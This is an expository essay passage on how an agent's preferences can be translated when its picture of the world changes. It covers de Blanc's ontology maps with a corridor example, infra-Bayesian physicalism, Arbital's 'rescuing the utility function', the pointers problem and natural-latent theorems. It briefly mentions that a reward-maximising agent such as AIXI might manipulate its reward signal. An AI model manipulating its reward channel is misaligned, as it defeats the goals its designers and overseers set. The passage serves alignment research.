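Nesov accepted that these approaches might conceivably work. He claimed that his own approach had the advantage of starting from programs and strategies, which mathematicians already understand, but he admitted that it was unclear what to do next.

Dai's objection seems right. A person's program produces her mistakes as well as her sensible choices. In some states she gambles away her rent, but her syntactic preference is supposed to specify what she should do in those states. Extracting it requires separating her preferences from her errors. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this can't be done from behaviour and simplicity alone. Nesov's method could also use the program's internal structure, but he didn't say which parts of that structure would count as preferences.

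### Goals about computations

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) also uses programs to avoid depending on a particular physical ontology. But the programs can be anywhere in the universe, so an agent's goal can concern more than its own mind. "Infra-Bayesian" refers to a theory of uncertainty in which, roughly, an agent considers a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and prepares for the worst of them.

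In Kosoy's theory, an agent's goal depends on which computations the universe runs and what their outputs are. Roughly, the universe runs a computation if a different output would have meant different physical facts. A pocket calculator runs the sum 2 + 3, for example, because its display would be different if the sum were 6. The same computation could run in a universe of atoms or of quantum fields. A mother who thinks of her daughter's mind as a computation, and wants it to run in happy circumstances, can therefore keep this preference even if her theory of physics changes completely.

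This works less well for preferences about other things. Copper is not a computation, so the agent that wants copper can't state its goal directly in these terms. Similarly, Nora could state a preference for her mind to run the experience of tasting tea, but she couldn't directly state a preference for there to be tea in the cup. In the original version of the theory, running an additional computation also can never make an outcome worse, which makes it hard to express the wish that a suffering mind should not exist.

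The theory also does not determine which computation is the daughter. The mother could choose the program that her daughter's brain runs today, which would be a kind of rigid reading. A conversation would then be an input to the program, so the daughter could learn from it and still be the same computation. Surgery that changed how she responds to conversations would be an edit to the program. Both Kosoy's theory and Nesov's rely on some such distinction between inputs and edits. An engineer can usually make this distinction for a computer, but it is harder for a brain, because conversations and drugs both alter the connections between brain cells.

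## Translating a preference into a new picture of the world

Kosoy's theory can't directly express a goal about copper, so the copper agent needs another way to resolve an ontological crisis. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent taught classical physics that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms, so if it then adopts a quantum ontology that makes no reference to atoms, it can no longer tell which states have the right temperature.

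The agent could avoid the crisis if its goal concerned only the signals it receives, since the possible signals stay the same whatever it believes about their source. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI works this way, maximising the values that arrive through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually want it to change something in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. He therefore looks for a systematic way to translate a utility function from one ontology to another. A programmer could then write the utility function for an ontology she understands, and the method would translate it into many others before she turned the agent on.

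### De Blanc's model of an ontology

De Blanc represents an ontology as a finite list of states that the world could be in. The agent doesn't observe these states directly. At each step it performs an action, the world enters a state, and the agent receives a signal that depends only on that state. The ontology also includes a table *T*ˣ for each action *x*, which gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table *A*, which gives the probability of each signal in each state.

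Let *T*₀ˣ and *A*₀ be the tables of the old ontology, and *T*₁ˣ and *A*₁ those of the new one. De Blanc assumes that the available actions and signals stay the same. The agent has a utility function *U* for the old states and needs one for the new states. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each new state to one or more old states, with a probability for each. The utility of a new state *y* is then the average utility of the old states that correspond to it:

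*U*′(*y*) = Σ over *x* of φ(*x* | *y*) × *U*(*x*)

He sets three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two ontologies, not on the names of their states. If the ontologies are identical apart from the names, φ should match their states one to one. If they are nearly identical, the match should be nearly one to one. He thinks the third requirement matters most in practice, because two models of the same reality should resemble each other.

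To measure how well φ meets these requirements, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not exactly reverse φ. He then checks whether each ontology can simulate the other. For example, to predict what an action will do in the new ontology, the agent can translate its present state into old terms, predict the result with the old tables, and translate that result back. The result should be close to the prediction from the new tables. After translating the states, the agent should also predict the same signals with either ontology.

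The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, which shows how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If one ontology implies that an outcome is certain and the translated prediction gives it probability *q*, the divergence is −ln *q*. This is 0 when *q* is 1, and it becomes infinite when *q* is 0. De Blanc chooses the pair of maps that makes this total as small as possible:

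Σ over *x* of *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σ over *x* of *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

(The paper prints an extra map in each of the two signal terms, which would make the tables impossible to multiply, but its explanation in words gives this formula.)

### The corridor with an extra square

De Blanc's one worked example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth square has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

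The second column below shows the map his program found, and the third shows the utilities for his agent. The last two columns show the utilities that the same map gives for two other goals. The first goal assigns the old squares utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the second assigns 1 to the old third square and 0 to the rest.

| New square | Old equivalent | Goal: right end | Goal: as far right as possible | Goal: old third square |
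|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 1.5 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as one would expect. This result comes largely from the signals. If φ mapped the new right end to the old third square, the old ontology would predict that the agent sees neither end. That would give what the agent actually sees a probability of 0 and make the total infinite.

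The middle square of the new ontology has no single counterpart in the old one, where it translates to either the second or the third square. In the new ontology, an agent that moves right from the middle is certain to reach the fourth square. In the old one, the same move takes it to the third or fourth square. Translated back, this gives a 36 per cent chance that the agent is on the new fourth square, a 50 per cent chance that it has reached the right end, and a 14 per cent chance that it hasn't moved. The divergence for this one prediction is −ln 0.36, or about 1. Since four squares can't match five exactly, every map has some errors of this kind.

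De Blanc observes that an agent that translates a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers its original information. This is true of the ends and roughly true of the two inner squares of the old corridor, each of which returns to itself with a probability of about 85 per cent. But the new middle square returns to itself only 28 per cent of the time, and more often comes back as one of its neighbours, which would matter if the goal concerned the middle but is harmless when it concerns the right end.

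### Where the method gives doubtful answers

De Blanc mentions another answer to the corridor problem, though he says it stretches plausibility somewhat. The corridor is longer than the agent expected, so if the agent had wanted to be three steps from the left end, it could stand one step from the right end. In the old corridor, the square three steps from the left end was the right end, so the agent's choices could never have shown which description gave its goal. The old third square is ambiguous in the same way, since it was both third from the left and next to the right end. The map gives the full utility of 1 to the new square next to the right end, and half as much to the new square that is third from the left. This would be wrong for an agent whose old preference was about counting from the left.

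The search can also end in different places. De Blanc used hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and makes small improvements until it can find no more. It stopped at several different pairs of maps, and he reports the best from ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computing for large ontologies. He leaves open how to extend it to continuous models, to time steps of different lengths, and to agents whose sensors have changed, such as the copper agent with the edited detector. Constantin (2015), in *What's a good ontology?*, adds that much work remains on robustness, such as when a model's answer stays the same after the number of its variables changes.

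The requirement that only structure matters creates a further problem, which de Blanc doesn't discuss. Suppose an agent owns a painting and wants it to be genuine, not a perfect forgery, but nothing the agent can do will change or reveal which it is. The states "genuine" and "forgery" then have the same transitions and the same signals. De Blanc's total is 0 for a map that takes genuine to genuine, but also for a map that swaps the two. The swapped map reverses the agent's preference, and nothing in the method rules it out.

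Putnam's two liquids raise the same difficulty, because in 1750 water and XYZ looked and behaved alike. De Blanc's method is in effect an internal-role account of content that represents the roles as tables of probabilities. It requires the old mind's whole predictive model and its utilities, but not the history of that mind's contact with things. A causal theorist would use that history to tell the genuine painting from the forgery.

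### An adaptor from the new terms to the old

De Blanc's φ is an adaptor: it translates a state of the new ontology into old terms so that the old utility function can be applied to it. One could also build an adaptor by studying how a mind sorts things into its categories. For instance, the copper agent's engineers could use the new atomic model to calculate what signals an arrangement of atoms would send to the agent's detector, and then count the objects that the detector would label A. This method requires detailed knowledge of the sorting procedure but no search through possible maps.

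But the result has the same limits as the detector. The adaptor would count both copper and the suppliers' alloy, so the engineers would still have to decide which of them the agent's goal is about.

An adaptor also has trouble with situations the old ontology rules out. Suppose someone believes that an immaterial soul does all of a person's thinking. Brain damage that changes a person's thoughts can't occur in her ontology, so no old state corresponds to it. The opposite trouble arises when the old ontology distinguishes two things that the new one treats as the same. She might think her friend would survive being teleported but would die if a machine scanned him, destroyed him and printed a copy. Her new physics may describe both processes in the same way.

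To get further, she would have to ask why the old distinction mattered to her. The printed copy is good enough if she cares that a friend who agrees to lunch will later remember the plan and turn up, but it may not be if she cares that he is the same person in some deeper sense. Her habits of sorting people into friends and strangers developed before anyone had such a machine, so they might not contain the answer.

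In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong treats easy and hard cases of extending a concept as one problem. A car painted a slightly different colour is still a car, because there is only one obvious way to extend the concept to it. After an extreme change of ontology, he says, it may be really unclear what to do. He considers the problem central to AI alignment, partly because AI systems may come to extend their capabilities to new situations more easily than their goals.

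### Rescuing the utility function

A person in an ontological crisis might conclude that what she valued never existed. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues against this reaction with an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake. Its members want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles vibrating and bumping into one another. When the members imagine vibrating particles, they feel no pleasant warmth, and some despair because they think there is "really" no heat.

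Arbital recommends that people who learn that heat consists of moving particles go on valuing heat, and learn to feel about the particles as they did about warmth. Its general rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. Someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter will then still prefer it. The entry compares heat to a sock. Nobody thinks socks are an illusion because they consist of threads, since we can easily picture how the threads form a sock. It is harder to picture how firing neurons could be happiness, but Arbital says the same reasoning applies.

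This advice is clearly sensible in the case of heat, but whether it changes what the preference means depends on which theory of content is right. If "heat" always referred to whatever physical property people were in contact with, the species has wanted disordered kinetic energy all along, and the rescue changes only its beliefs and feelings. If "heat" meant something basic that has no parts, nothing ever satisfied the old preference, and the rescue supplies a new one. Arbital avoids this question by offering the rule as advice about what to value, not as a theory of what people already valued.

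The rule is harder to apply when an old concept covers several things. Suppose the species had counted both a fireplace and a chilli pepper as warm. It then learns that a fire has a lot of disordered kinetic energy, while a cold pepper merely affects some of the same nerves. On Arbital's account, the species could value two physical kinds of warm thing, or change its mind about peppers. The first choice keeps the old ranking, but the second might be better if the species had valued peppers only because it mistook them for something like fire.

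Sometimes a person has built a theory on top of her feelings. If the species had believed heat was a fluid called caloric, and had concluded that caloric made warmth good, it could try to save this theory by valuing the closest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. Arbital suggests that it should instead go back to its original feelings about warmth and attach them to kinetic energy. Similarly, someone who thinks goodness is whatever God wants, and then stops believing in God, could look for the nearest thing to a God or go back to the feelings she had before she formed the theory.

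Going back isn't always the better choice. Arbital's Alice believes in private property, partly because she has true information about how economies work. She then learns that objects are made of atoms and that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She could rethink ownership from scratch, but it seems more natural to say that people can own atoms and not worry about the ones she breathes out. Her theory, unlike the one about caloric, didn't rest on a factual mistake. The entry leaves open how much of a person's explicit morality to keep. It notes that many moral theories are incoherent or evil, but that people may have reached some of their best principles through false beliefs, such as the belief that God created all souls equal, which contributed to opposition to slavery.

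Rescuing a preference therefore requires distinguishing a mind's original feelings from its theories, and knowing which theories depend on errors. Consistency can't determine which values the agent should then end up with. An agent that has erased all its feelings about warmth and an agent that values kinetic energy are both consistent, and neither would want to become the other. Arbital appeals instead to the preferences of people who are still confused, who would presumably prefer not to end up valuing nothing.

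It also suggests asking what a person would value if she had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told her to be upset about it. This works well for heat, which she would probably enjoy just as much, but less well as a test of whether her preference has survived. Someone raised without religion might never have cared about pleasing God, but that doesn't show what a former believer's preference was about.

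### Choosing among utility functions that agree on average

De Blanc's method gives a new state the average utility of its old equivalents, and Colthurst (2013) doubts that the agent would want this. Suppose a robot believes that its world is a line with positions 0 to 9, and its utility is the number of its position. It then discovers that there are 100 positions, 0 to 99, and that each old position was a block of ten new ones. If φ maps each new position to its old block, positions 30 to 39 all have a utility of 3. The robot has no reason to move from 30 to 39, but moving from 39 to 40 gains it a full point. Colthurst thinks the robot would probably prefer a smooth increase.

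A commenter replied that de Blanc's φ is probabilistic, so the new utilities need not jump. The corridor example partly supports this. When the agent's goal is to go as far right as possible, the middle square has a utility of about 1.5, halfway between its neighbours. But the steps are still uneven, since the agent gains 1 by moving from the first square to the second and only 0.5 by moving from the second to the third.

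Colthurst proposes to choose *U*′ directly, and requires that it agree with the old utilities on average:

average of *U*′(*y*) over every new state *y* with φ(*y*) = *x* must equal *U*(*x*)

He suggests *U*′(*y*) = *y* ÷ 10 for the robot. This doesn't quite meet the condition, because the average over positions 30 to 39 is 3.45, not 3. Subtracting 0.45 from every utility corrects this and leaves the robot's choices unchanged.

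Many other functions meet the condition. One gives position 35 a utility of 30 and the rest of its block 0, and treats every other block the same way. A robot with this function would prefer position 15, worth 10, to position 99, worth 0. To exclude such functions, Colthurst gives each possible utility function a prior probability and picks the most probable one that meets the condition. The prior expresses what he calls meta-preferences, which are preferences about what sort of utility function to have. He suggests favouring functions that give similar utilities to states a few actions apart, that respect symmetries in how the robot's actions work, and that a short, fast program can compute.

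These meta-preferences settle questions that the old utility function leaves open. Colthurst imagines a robot that prefers a sure amount of some resource to an even chance of twice as much. If it later discovers another resource, its old utilities don't imply that it should be equally cautious about the new one. He says there is no predetermined right answer, so a designer has to supply meta-preferences along with the utility function. People may lack adequate meta-preferences. He remarks that evolution gave him desires about sugar and spiders, but no satisfactory way to translate them into desires about quantum wave functions.

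The averaging condition has a problem if every new state counts equally. Suppose a cup of tea was worth 20 to Nora, and she then learns to distinguish Assam, worth 22, from Ceylon, worth 18. The average is still 20. If she next learns that there are two kinds of Assam, each worth 22, the average rises to about 20.7, and she has to lower some of her utilities to meet the condition again. She shouldn't have to, because neither the tea nor her enjoyment of it has changed. Weighting each kind by how often she expects to drink it would help, but her preferences would then depend on her expectations.

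Colthurst also thinks that an agent rarely has to search for φ, because the evidence for a new ontology usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, limited relative velocities to the speed of light and explained how to combine them. This seems right when an agent changes its ontology because of evidence. An agent whose engineers just install a new model doesn't get this help, and may still need something like de Blanc's search.

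### Keeping the first ontology for valuing

Another proposal is to anchor an agent permanently to its first ontology. The agent could build whatever models it needed for prediction, but it would have to assign value using the concepts it started with. Colthurst's robot would be indifferent among positions 30 to 39, because its original concepts don't distinguish them. This is a defect if the robot wanted to reach the end of the line rather than just the last of its old positions.

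Human beings may work somewhat like this. A commenter on Arbital's entry found it strange that a person's theories of heat keep changing while the experience of heat stays the same and underlies all her thinking. If a person's likes and dislikes attach to such experiences, then when her theories of physics change, she only needs to translate her preferences about things she won't experience, such as the temperature of a distant planet.

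An anchored agent still needs an adaptor, because it has to describe its new situations in old terms, but its translation errors don't build up. For example, a corridor agent might want to stand on the old third square. If it rewrites its utilities for five squares, discards the originals, and then learns that the corridor had four squares after all, it must translate the new utilities back. With de Blanc's two maps, the third square is then worth 0.86 instead of 1, and the second is worth 0.13 instead of 0. An anchored agent would still have the original utilities.

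Fixing an agent's whole ontology would be a more drastic measure. Del Rivo (2024), in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts*, asks whether one can "lock" an ontology without damaging the agent's ability to learn, since an agent that can't form new concepts may be unable to update its beliefs reliably. Anchoring only the evaluations should avoid this problem, provided the agent can connect its new concepts to its old ones.

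This proposal requires the old mind's complete set of concepts as well as its utilities, and it leaves open how to apply those concepts to cases they never covered. It also gives great authority to whichever ontology came first. De Blanc's programmers can choose a first ontology that they understand, but a child doesn't choose hers. If she first understood "good" as "what my parents allow", she would have reason to object to being held to that concept for life.

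### Whether some values survive better than others

All these methods start with a utility function and try to translate it into the new picture of the world. In *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?*, Richard Ngo considers whether people would still care about the same things after the change. He begins with arguments like the one about the stamp collector who pays thirty cents to end up with her original stamp. She may have been irrational, or she may enjoy such bets and be willing to pay for them. Many people have the opposite preference and will give up money to avoid betting.

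Ngo thinks this preference becomes harder to maintain once someone understands reasoning under uncertainty. Every action with an uncertain result is a kind of bet, so "betting" is no longer a basic category. He worries that the same will happen to many human values. He sees them as generalisations of rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which are themselves rough proxies for reproductive success. Such concepts tend to be limited and messy, and he expects people to find it hard to keep caring about them once they deeply understand them, especially at a large scale. He also thinks happiness might not make much sense as a concept given a complete understanding of minds.

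The betting example is weaker than it looks. A commenter pointed out that someone can object to high-risk gambles and still buy groceries, even if both involve uncertainty. A more general theory often lets a person keep an old distinction and state it more exactly, in this case as a difference in the size of the risk. Another commenter made the related point that happiness is a useful part of our models of people, so deciding that it "isn't real" would partly be a choice to use models that leave it out, and people may have preferences about which models others use to interpret them.

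Thane Ruthenis, also commenting on the post, argued that real values are fully robust to changes in how we picture the world. People didn't stop valuing one another when they concluded that humans are made of atoms and don't have immortal souls. A believer who loses her faith may find that she valued a sense of spiritual purpose, which she can now pursue directly. If she did value God himself, she is like a child whose mother hasn't baked the cake she promised. The child is disappointed but still values cake. Others replied that the cases differ, because the value of cake doesn't depend on any cake existing, whereas a believer may think that things are good only because God exists.

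One reply imagined a robot that values only pleasant experiences and then discovers that no being in its universe can have any. Ruthenis accepted that the universe would be worthless to such a robot, but did not see this as a problem for his view. This suggests that the two sides mean different things when they say a value survives. The same states would still satisfy the robot's preference, so its content is unchanged, but it no longer gives the robot a reason to choose one action over another. Ngo is concerned with whether people will keep endorsing and acting on their values, and the robot's case gives no evidence that they will.

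Ruthenis also suggested that values might be defined as whatever survives changes of ontology. That would make his claim true by definition, because anything that didn't survive would not have been a value. We also couldn't ask whether the believer's preference for pleasing God survived, since the answer would depend on what she did later.

Even a value that clearly survives might not have a unique successor. Ngo's *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two deontologists, people who think that morality consists of duties and prohibitions, who both object to coercion. They come to believe that a mind contains several subagents, and that one can pressure the others, for instance by causing intense guilt. One deontologist decides that her principle covers only the coercion of other people, so she can still force herself to do her duty. The other decides that coercion within a mind is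 wrong too, and lets her sense of duty pressure her less. Both still condemn everything they used to condemn in other people's behaviour. Their old principle did not mention subagents, so neither can use it to show that the other has translated it wrongly.

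## When the original content can and cannot be recovered

The two deontologists' new picture of the mind added a distinction that their old principle didn't cover. A change of ontology can also remove a distinction that an old preference depended on. In that case, a correct translation of the preference may not exist, and a short proof shows when this happens.

### A condition for exact recovery

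Suppose a theorist has a list of every state the world could be in. Let *f* be the function that sorts these states into the agent's old concepts, and *g* the function that sorts them into its new ones. Let *u* be the agent's utility function, which gives a value to each old concept. The original value of a state *w* is then *u*(*f*(*w*)). To recover its preference, the agent needs a function *v* on the new concepts that gives every state its original value:

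*v*(*g*(*w*)) = *u*(*f*(*w*)) for every *w*

Such a function exists if and only if *g* never puts two states with different original values under the same new concept.

To prove this, suppose first that *v* exists and that *g* puts *w* and *w*′ under the same concept. The value *v* gives a state depends only on its new concept, so *v* gives both states the same value. Since *v* gives every state its original value, the two original values are equal. Now suppose instead that all the states under each new concept have the same original value. Then defining *v* of a concept as the value its states share gives every state its original value. This *v* is unique, except that concepts with no states under them can have any value.

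A more detailed ontology always meets the condition. If Nora valued every cup of tea at 20 and then learns to tell Assam from Ceylon, she can recover her old preference by valuing both at 20, although she may now like one better. A less detailed ontology may also meet it. An agent that never cared about the difference between brass and tin keeps its original preferences if it treats them as one metal.

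The condition requires *f* to sort every state on the list. An agent whose old ontology ruled out some of these states, such as the believer in souls, must extend its old concepts before the condition can apply.

### Copper and brass under one concept

The copper agent values copper objects at 1 and brass objects at 0. Suppose an intervention leaves it with a single concept that covers both. The condition fails because the new concept includes objects with different original values. Any value the engineers assign to this concept will be wrong by at least 0.5 for at least one of the metals.

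A natural choice is the average original value of the objects the agent knows about. With 6 copper objects and 10 brass ones, the average is 6 ÷ 16 = 0.375. If the engineers offer the agent a box of 5 copper objects or a box of 9 brass ones, it values the copper at 5 × 0.375 = 1.875 and the brass at 9 × 0.375 = 3.375, so it takes the brass. The original agent valued the copper at 5 and the brass at nothing.

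No other value would help, because any positive value makes the agent prefer nine objects to five, and a value of 0 makes it indifferent. A negative value would make it choose the copper, but it would then prefer an empty box to either.

The average is still a sensible choice in one respect. The original agent would also have valued an object at 0.375 if it had picked one at random from the sixteen and couldn't see which metal it was. But an agent that merely can't see the metal has a reason to find out. Suppose it can choose between a sealed box of 5 objects and a sealed box of 9. Each box contains only one metal, with a 0.375 chance of copper. Without more information it takes the larger box, worth 3.375 on average. If it can first test the larger box, it will keep that box if it holds copper and take the smaller one otherwise, for an average of

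0.375 × 9 + 0.625 × (0.375 × 5) ≈ 4.55

The original agent would therefore give up to 1.17 for the test. The agent with the single concept would give up nothing, because it cannot represent what the test would reveal. The averaged value thus leads to the same choice as the old preference when the test result is unknown, but it removes the reason to find out the result.

### Losing the record of the old concepts

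The proof treats *f* as given, but an intervention may erase the only record of it. Suppose the copper agent's new model distinguishes copper from brass, and its engineers have deleted the old detector. They know the old utilities were 1 for A and 0 for B, but not whether A meant copper or brass. One assignment recovers the original preference and the other reverses it, and the engineers can't use the condition to determine which is which. With ten old labels and ten new concepts, there would be 3,628,800 ways to match them one to one.

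Other evidence might fill the gap. A note that the agent once took 6 copper objects and left 10 brass ones would settle the matter, if the agent knew what was in the boxes and pursued its preference competently. If Nora used the word "tea" as her neighbours did, they can tell her friends which drink she meant. But even a complete history might leave *f* in dispute, because theories of content disagree about cases such as the suppliers' alloy. A new concept that merges the alloy with copper does no harm if the agent's old concept covered both, but it destroys the preference if the old concept covered only copper.

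### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth describes a similar difficulty for a machine trying to help a person. A latent variable is a quantity in an agent's model that the agent uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. Trees and other people's feelings are latent variables, since a person's eyes receive only light. Wentworth argues that what people value depends mostly on latent variables, and on how these really are rather than on people's estimates of them. Someone who hopes that a friend missing for ten years is living happily wants it to be true, though she may never find out.

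Suppose a machine shows this woman pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In one world, a mass killing is taking place in a country she never hears about. She would rank that world very low if she knew, but the pictures don't show the killing. If she gives low ranks only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, the machine may infer that she objects to the news coverage. It could instead ask her to rank descriptions of its possible actions, but then she would have to predict their effects herself. Some actions might not fit her model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted anyone's a thousand years ago.

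The pointers problem is to find out what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "corresponds" means. In the notation above, the problem is to find *f*. Observing the person's choices isn't enough to solve it fully. If nothing she does affects a certain stranger's happiness, we can't learn from her choices how she values it, even though she may value it a great deal. If the machine judges outcomes with her model, it will make the same false predictions she does, but if it uses a better model, her latent variables may have no counterpart there.

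Wentworth does not think the problem always has a solution. His example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts and would not be satisfied with just believing they are happy. Her preference may keep its content but stop influencing her choices, like the robot's preference for pleasant experiences in a universe without any. In that case *f* maps every real state of the world to "no ghosts", and a *v* that gives every state the same value meets the recovery condition. But if her idea of a ghost is too confused for her to say what would count as one, *f* has no definite output.

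Trees are an easier case. The same pattern occurs in many places, and examining one tree helps predict what others will be like. Wentworth thinks even an alien with a radically different model could recognise this pattern, because its usefulness for prediction doesn't depend on anyone's way of thinking.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) develops this idea into a theorem about when one agent's concepts must have counterparts in another agent's model. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same world. Their models give the same probability to every combination of values of two observable quantities, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain these quantities with different latent variables, *L* in Alice's model and *M* in Bob's.

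The theorem uses two conditions. Mediation requires a latent variable to explain all the dependence between the observables. For someone who already knows *L*, seeing *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *L*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *L*) × *P*(*X*₂ | *L*)

Redundancy requires that one can work out the latent variable from either observable alone. There must be functions *h*₁ and *h*₂ such that

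*L* = *h*₁(*X*₁) = *h*₂(*X*₂)

A natural latent is a latent variable that meets both conditions. Suppose the copper agent's engineers cut each of its objects in half, and let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be detailed descriptions of the two halves. The halves are always the same metal, so either description is enough to identify the object's metal. If the halves have nothing else in common, the metal also explains all the dependence between the descriptions, so it is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's own example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. The temperature can be estimated accurately from any sizeable portion of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant portions are nearly independent.

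The main theorem applies when *L* and *M* both satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that *L* is a function of *M*, whichever latent variable Bob uses, if and only if *L* is a natural latent.

A natural latent gives this guarantee because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given any value of *M*, so *h*₁(*X*₁) and *h*₂(*X*₂) are too. But these two quantities are always equal, which is possible only if neither varies once *M* is fixed. If each had a 30 per cent chance of being "copper" and a 70 per cent chance of being "brass", for example, and they were independent, they would differ 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of the time. So each value of *M* goes with exactly one value of *L*, which makes *L* a function of *M*.

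For the converse, suppose *L* is a function of every latent variable that Bob might use. Bob could use *X*₁, because someone who knows *X*₁ learns nothing about *X*₂ by seeing *X*₁ again. So *L* must be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also use *X*₂, so *L* must be a function of *X*₂ too, which makes *L* redundant. Since *L* satisfies mediation by assumption, it is a natural latent.

We can now connect the theorem to preferences. Let *k* be the function that takes each value of *M* to the corresponding value of *L*. If Alice's utility function *u* depends only on *L*, then

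*v*(*m*) = *u*(*k*(*m*))

recovers her preference in Bob's terms. This works for any *u*, because Bob's latent variable can't merge two states that differ in *L*. An agent with only one concept for copper and brass could not fully explain why the two halves of an object resemble each other. If Bob is Alice after a change of ontology, the theorem identifies some of the preferences that are certain to have a translation. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use it in a similar way, to check whether their concepts are likely to carry over into later theories.

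### A thousand flips of a biased coin

Few concepts meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate version. It measures error in bits of entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about a quantity. The result of a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and a result known in advance has zero.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and thinks every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it in two batches of 1,000. Let *L* be whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch, and let *M* be the coin's bias. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so *M* satisfies mediation exactly. Carol can read *L* off the first batch with certainty and can nearly always guess it from the second. When she uses the second batch, her remaining uncertainty about *L* averages 0.058 bits. Most of it comes from coins whose bias is within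 about 0.03 of one half. These make up about 6 per cent of the possible coins, and for them heads and tails are almost equally likely to be the majority in the first batch.

The approximate theorem limits the uncertainty about *L* that remains once someone knows *M*:

entropy of *L* given *M* ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

The actual entropy is about 0.04 bits, well below the limit. Suppose Carol collects coins and prefers those that gave mostly heads in their first batch of tosses. If she switches to a theory that describes coins only by their bias, she can value a bias above one half at 1 and a lower bias at 0. Her new values will differ from her old sorting for about 1.3 per cent of coins, nearly all of them close to fair.

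The majority is not a natural latent. Two batches from a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time will both contain about 900 heads, and a shared majority doesn't explain why the counts are that close. Carol can still translate her preference, because the first half of the proof requires only that *L* is redundant and *M* satisfies mediation. So for recovering a preference, it matters more that the old concept is redundant than that it satisfies mediation.

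A small error in bits can be a large error in value. Suppose one case in 1,000 is worth −10,000 and the others are each worth 1. A translation that treats all the cases alike loses only about 0.011 bits of information, but it assigns a value of 1 to a gamble whose original expected utility was about −9. An earlier post, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, also cautions that low entropy may not imply that one quantity determines another in any other sense.

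### When the two models predict different things

The proof assumes that *h*₁(*X*₁) and *h*₂(*X*₂) are always equal in both Alice's model and Bob's. This follows because the two models make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, but an intervention on a mind can change its predictions. Suppose an engineer edits the copper agent so that it thinks the metals in an object's two halves are unrelated. If it gives each half a 37.5 per cent chance of being copper, it expects the halves to match only about 53 per cent of the time. It no longer needs a variable for the metal of the whole object, and nothing guarantees that "copper object" has a counterpart in its new model.

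The models have to agree only about *X*₁ and *X*₂, so the theorem can still apply when they disagree about many other things. The hypnotist who convinced Nora that the café had run out of tea presumably didn't change what she expects one half of a cup to reveal about the other. But an agent often adopts a new ontology because its old predictions were wrong. When the agent in the corridor discovers a fifth square, it changes its prediction of what it will see after three steps from the left end. The theorem then doesn't apply to those observations, though de Blanc's maps still give a translation.

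Even where the models agree, the theorem shows only that *k* exists. Finding *k* requires knowing *h*₁ or *h*₂, which describe how Alice recognised the old concept, and an intervention might erase these too. The function may also be hard to compute. Bob's latent variable could be *X*₁ itself, for example a complete record of every atom in half an object. The metal is a function of that record, but Bob might need a lot of chemistry to find the function.

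### Concepts that observations only partly reveal

Some useful concepts fail redundancy because no observation is enough to determine them exactly. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), a later-withdrawn proof by Wentworth and Lorell, gives the example of a room whose temperature affects whether a mirror is foggy and whether a person has goose pimples. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the person's skin by looking at the mirror. If they know only whether the mirror is foggy, checking the skin adds almost nothing to what they can infer about the temperature, though neither observation gives its exact value. A variable like this is a stochastic natural latent. If a person could work it out exactly from either observable, it would be a deterministic natural latent.

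Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever there is an approximate stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one with comparable errors. In the example, the deterministic latent would be roughly whether the temperature is one that fogs the mirror. That would be too coarse for someone who prefers a room at 24 degrees to one at 22 if the mirror fogs at both temperatures or at neither. So the conjecture helps find a concept that will carry over, but that concept may not be the one the agent valued.

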